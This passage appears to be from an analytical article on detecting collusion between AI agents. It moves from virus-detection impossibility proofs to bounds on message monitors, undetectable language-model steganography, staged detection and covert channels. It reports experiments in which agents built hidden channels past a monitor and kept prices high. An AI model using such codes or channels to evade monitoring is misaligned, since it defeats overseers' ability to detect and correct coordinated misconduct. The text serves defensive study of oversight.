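2. If D reports that P is a virus, P stops. It never infects anything, so it isn't a virus, and D is wrong.
3. If D reports that P is not a virus, P infects other programs. It is therefore a virus, and D is wrong again.

The same argument works for any D, so no procedure can classify every program correctly. The proof requires D to classify every possible program, including ones nobody would write.

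Monitoring what programs do, rather than examining their code, doesn't make perfect detection possible either. Cohen gives the example of a compiler that produces a new version of itself, which counts as a virus under his definition. It spreads only when it receives certain inputs, so a detector would have to examine the inputs to recognize which ones make it spread, and it can't do that perfectly.

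The theorem does not rule out a scanner that detects one particular virus. Cohen wrote that for any given virus, some method can detect it, but that no method can detect every virus. If a virus marks infected programs with the line 1234567, a scanner can look for that line, but the virus writer can then change it to 123456.

### A virus that no detector gets entirely right

Chess and White (2000) proved a stronger result about a single virus in *An Undetectable Computer Virus*. They treat a polymorphic virus as a set of programs, each of which can eventually produce all the others. In their virus, one part of the code can be any program, and each copy runs that part on itself before deciding whether to spread.

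For any detector C, one possible version of the virus's code contains C itself in the variable part. If C flags that version, the code stops without spreading, so it isn't a copy of the virus and C has raised a false alarm. If C doesn't flag it, the code spreads, and C has missed a real copy.

Cohen's theorem allows each detector to fail on a different virus, but Chess and White describe a single virus that defeats every detector, even if researchers have captured it and understand it completely. The first version of this virus needs an unlimited supply of random bits, while the second uses a counter instead. The result also holds for detectors that mistake one virus for another, as long as they never flag a program that has no virus.

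Chess and White didn't think this mattered much in practice, because a scanner could flag every program with the virus's general structure, whatever the variable part contained. It would catch all the real copies, and no user would complain about its false alarms, which would be programs that contain the virus's code but happen to stop before spreading.

### A hard puzzle inside a short virus

These proofs place no limit on a program's length or running time. A real computer has limited memory, so in principle a detector could follow a program through every state the machine can be in. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states.

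Spinellis (2002) therefore studied an easier problem, recognizing variants of one known virus of limited length on a known type of computer. The proof that this problem is NP-complete uses satisfiability, the problem of whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Detecting malware in several pieces is also NP-complete in general, so nobody has a method that solves every case of either problem quickly.

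Spinellis imagines a virus in which each new copy tests one combination of values and records whether any combination so far has worked. For the formula "(x or y) and not x", the four tests go like this:

| Test | x | y | Is the formula true? | Record in the next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | False | No | None has worked |
| 2 | True | False | No | None has worked |
| 3 | False | True | Yes | One has worked |
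| 4 | True | True | No | One has worked |

Suppose a scanner finds a program that looks like the final copy, with the record "one has worked". That program is a real descendant of the virus only if some combination makes the formula true. A detector that was both quick and always correct would therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly.

Here too, a scanner can ignore the record and flag anything with the right structure. Spinellis points out that this check takes time proportional to the file's length. The hard cases are also unlike real viruses. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a virus that made one copy a second would need about 4 × 10²² years to produce the final copy.

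### Why antivirus products worked anyway

All three proofs require a detector that never makes a mistake, but antivirus customers never needed one. Chess and White consider detection acceptable if it finds every copy of a virus that can spread and falsely flags only a tiny number of the harmless programs on people's computers. Every widely used scanner would also flag an enormous number of harmless programs that nobody has written, but those errors affect no one.

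Spinellis was more worried that metamorphic viruses would leave scanners with patterns too short to be distinctive. An 18-gigabyte disk full of music files probably contains any given four-byte pattern, because there are about 4.3 billion such patterns and each would appear about four times in that much random data.

Agents' messages are more like this second problem. A scanner can flag every program with a strange structure without raising many false alarms, because harmless programs rarely have one. But if a coded message looks like an ordinary remark about deliveries, a rule broad enough to catch it will also flag the ordinary remarks that honest agents send every day.

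### Measuring how normal a message looks

How well a monitor can separate coded messages from honest ones depends on how different they are. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring this by the divergence between innocent text and text that carries a hidden message. If P(t) is the probability of text t in innocent writing and Q(t) its probability in message-bearing writing, the divergence is

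D = the sum of P(t) × ln(P(t)/Q(t)) over all texts t.

The natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. D is zero only if every text is equally likely with and without a hidden message, which is the classical definition of perfect steganography.

In the example of the two prisoners, innocent writers chose "night" over "evening" 30% of the time. If the prisoners' code makes them choose it 50% of the time, the divergence is

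0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) ≈ 0.08 nats.

If the code makes them choose it 37% of the time, the divergence is only about 0.01 nats.

Ghanem uses Cachin's measure to limit what any monitor of messages can achieve. The monitor's rule, however complicated, amounts to a list of texts that it flags. Recall is the probability that a message-bearing text is on the list, and the false-alarm rate is the probability that an innocent one is. The difference between them can't exceed the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(D/2). Therefore

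recall ≤ false-alarm rate + √(D/2),

or, since the miss rate is 1 minus recall,

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(D/2).

If a monitor flags messages at random, its false-alarm rate and miss rate add up to exactly 1. When the relative entropy between coded and ordinary messages is 0.01 nats, the two rates add up to at least 1 − √0.005 ≈ 0.93 for any monitor judging a single message. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can therefore catch at most about 8% of coded messages.

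Divergence adds up over independent messages, so a hundred of them have a total divergence of 1 nat, and the lower bound on the sum falls to 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.29. The table compares this bound with the lowest sum that any monitor could achieve against prisoners who choose "night" 37% of the time.

| Messages | Total divergence | Minimum sum under the bound | Lowest achievable sum in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
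| 1 | 0.01 nats | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.1 nats | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 1 nat | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 10 nats | 0 | 0.02 |

A monitor that reads enough messages will detect any code whose divergence stays above zero. If the prisoners choose "night" exactly 30% of the time, the divergence is zero, and the warden learns no more from a million messages than from one.

The figures in the last column are for a monitor that knows the exact probabilities in both kinds of writing, and nobody knows them for text written by AI. A real monitor would do worse. But agents' messages may not be independent, which can help the monitor. If the prisoners always use the same word in two letters in a row, the monitor can find the pattern by comparing letters, even though each one looks normal by itself.

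The monitor may also see only some of the messages. If it sees 25 of the 100 in the table, the total divergence is 0.25 nats, and the sum of its error rates is at least 0.65.

Ghanem argues that hiding more information per message generally makes the text less like normal text. If so, detection would be no better than chance below some rate of hidden communication and possible above it. Ghanem planned to measure this rate but had not done so. The trade-off doesn't always hold, because cryptographers have shown that agents with the right shared resources can communicate without leaving any statistical trace.

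### Codes that no reader can detect

Hopper and colleagues proved in 2002 that, if one-way functions exist, two parties who share a secret key can hide messages from any monitor with a realistic amount of computing power. They also showed that some of these hidden messages can survive if the monitor makes limited changes to the text.

*Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt et al., 2023) shows how to hide a message in a language model's text with zero divergence from the model's ordinary text, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help a monitor detect it. The two parties need a shared key of random bits and access to the model's word probabilities. *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) gives a related method for hiding any message in a model's response. Without the key, a monitor provably can't distinguish the response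 from an ordinary one, and the hidden message doesn't lower the quality of the text.

A defender can't rule out hidden coordination by making sure that agents start without a shared key. In 2026 Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that agents can establish one during a conversation that looks innocent to a monitor reading all of it. According to Schroeder de Witt, agents can do without a key agreed in advance if their messages have enough entropy, meaning enough freedom in what they write, though both agents still need to know the method.

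These proofs show what is possible and are not evidence of what agents do. They assume that the sender controls exactly how the random choices in its text are made, but the software that runs an ordinary agent makes those choices. An agent with tools could gain this control by writing a program to compose the message. A defender can undermine the assumptions by restricting those tools, rewording messages or replacing free text with forms.

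Agents may also develop cruder codes without any cryptography. *Despite Instructions* (2026) tested agents that had no code and no open channel for agreeing on one. The sender had instructions to keep a value confidential, and a monitor inspected every message. The agents still developed a hidden channel from their earlier interactions. The receiver had learned how the sender wrote in different situations, so a true statement of public facts could reveal the private value. Sol, the newest and most capable model in the experiments, did this reliably.

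The monitor in that experiment had access only to the current message. A monitor that kept a record of earlier rounds might learn the same associations as the receiver, but this approach would not work against a code protected by a key.

### Evidence beyond the messages

A proof that hidden messages look normal doesn't cover what the recipient does with them. Denamganaï also concludes that if no monitor can detect a code from the messages alone, the evidence has to come from something the messages don't determine, such as the recipient's actions.

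Suppose one of two printer sellers runs low on stock on about half of all days, and only that seller and the marketplace know which days. On those days, the seller sends the other a securely coded signal to hold its price, in messages that look normal. The marketplace doesn't have the key, so it may not find a pattern even if it compares the messages with the second seller's prices.

But the marketplace can compare the second seller's prices with the first seller's stock. If the second seller holds its price on exactly the days when the stock is low, it is following information that it shouldn't have. A match on ten days in a row would happen by chance with probability

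(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

The marketplace would still have to rule out a common cause, such as a holiday that both empties the first seller's shelves and makes the second less likely to cut its price. A replay that changes only the message can do this more directly.

The theorems also don't cover a monitor that sees agents' activations. An agent that uses a hidden message has to process it, and a probe may detect this in the activations. The blackjack experiment didn't test this against a secure code, since a strong reader could also find the codes in the table talk. The probes may also have been detecting the agents' secret instructions rather than their use of hidden messages.

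Activations aren't guaranteed to reveal a code either. Schroeder de Witt points out that inspecting them works only if the relevant features are understandable, and that a model can be built to obscure those features. So actions and activations can provide evidence where messages can't, but no theorem guarantees that they will.

### Ten colluding runs in a million

Most detectors fail for a more ordinary reason long before they reach these theoretical limits. Suppose a company runs its agents a million times a day and one run in 100,000 involves collusion. That makes 10 colluding runs and 999,990 honest ones. Suppose also that the company's detector has a recall of 45% at a 1% false-alarm rate. On an average day it flags

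10 × 0.45 = 4.5 colluding runs and 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 honest ones.

Only about one alarm in 2,200 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the company needs more than 200 people working eight-hour days to find four or five real cases a day, and it still misses half of all real cases.

One remedy is to check in stages. The company runs a cheap detector on everything and a more expensive one only on what the first has flagged. Suppose the second and third checks each have 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, and that their errors are independent:

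| Runs still flagged | Colluding | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 4.5 | 10,000 |
| After the second | 4.1 | 100 |
| After the third | 3.6 | 1 |

This also makes replays practical. At 46 replies per message, as in Denamganaï's test, replaying one message from each flagged run would take 460,000 replies a day, while replaying one from all runs would take 46 million.

Combining checks works less well when their errors aren't independent. If two probes both flag honest private agreements as collusion, the second might repeat half of the first one's 10,000 false alarms, leaving 5,000 instead of the 100 expected if the errors were independent. The checks should therefore use different kinds of evidence, such as activations for the first and a replay for the second. Even then, later checks can't recover colluding runs that the first one missed.

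The other remedy is to pool evidence about the same agents across runs. Suppose the million runs come from 100,000 pairs of agents that work together ten times each, and one pair colludes in every run. The company investigates a pair only if the detector flags at least four of its ten runs. With the same detector and independent errors, the colluding pair has a 73% chance of reaching four flags, while an honest pair has a chance of about two in a million. The expected number of false alarms falls from 10,000 runs to 0.2 pairs.

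Pooling works this well only if the agents keep the same identities and the false alarms are random. An honest pair whose normal teamwork resembles collusion could reach four flags every time. Colluders that change partners or collude only once would rarely reach four.

Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a detector's rate is below one in 100,000, a company would have to test it on about 300,000 honest runs with no false alarms. The blackjack test had 20 honest games, far too few to verify a rate that low.

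### Coordination without messages

A message monitor has nothing to find if the agents' incentives alone align them. Fish and colleagues (2026), whose work Denamganaï cites, found that pricing agents based on language models kept prices above the competitive level. Denamganaï's replay test also missed sellers linked only by a shared reward.

Agents can also coordinate by each choosing the option that stands out to both, which economists call a Schelling point. Two sellers choosing a price between $61 and $99 might both pick $90 because it is a round number. Copies of the same model are especially likely to find the same option obvious. Schroeder de Witt treats this shared knowledge as a resource for coordination and notes that nobody yet has good tools for controlling it.

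The operator can change the incentives instead. In the printer example, a seller that cut its price to $80 gained $500 on the first day, but the other seller matched it on the second and canceled the gain. If the marketplace allowed price changes only on Mondays, the first seller would gain $500 a day for a week, or $3,500, before the other could respond. Another week at the lower price would cancel that gain. An agent that cared only about the next ten days would now cut its price, though a more patient one would stay at $90.

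### Channels outside the message log

Even perfect analysis of messages misses communication through other channels. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote to each other through a store of software packages. Kovrr's *When 700 Agents Coordinate Without Being Told To* points out that most engineering organizations have a store like this and monitor it only for security flaws in the software, if at all. It recommends counting every shared place where agents can write, including file storage.

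Such a list would still leave out channels that nobody thinks of as storage. Schroeder de Witt starts from an example the computer scientist Butler Lampson published in 1973. A customer gives confidential data to a program, which sends a bill to the program's owner. The program can hide information about the customer in the exact amount of the bill. If the customer can calculate the bill instead, the channel disappears. If not, Lampson suggested reducing how much information the channel could carry.

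Schroeder de Witt argues that reducing a channel's capacity may not reduce the harm much when both sides can reason about what to send. Suppose the customer's record contains 10,000 bits and each bill can leak one. A program that leaked bits in order would need 10,000 bills to reveal the whole record. A strategic program could use the first bill to reveal whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, which may be the only fact the owner wants.

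Limiting the capacity of a hidden channel limits harm only if the sender cannot choose strategically what to leak, the sender and receiver have no shared idea of which fact matters most, or the channel carries less information than the most damaging fact contains. If the first two conditions don't hold and that fact is a single yes or no, the defender has to close the channel almost completely.

This argument is about incentives and doesn't prove what agents will do, but it suggests limiting what colluders can gain as well as what they can say. Two printer sellers need only one bit to agree to stay at $90, and a marketplace may never detect that bit. But if a third shop outside the agreement sells the same printer for $80, it will get all 100 customers.
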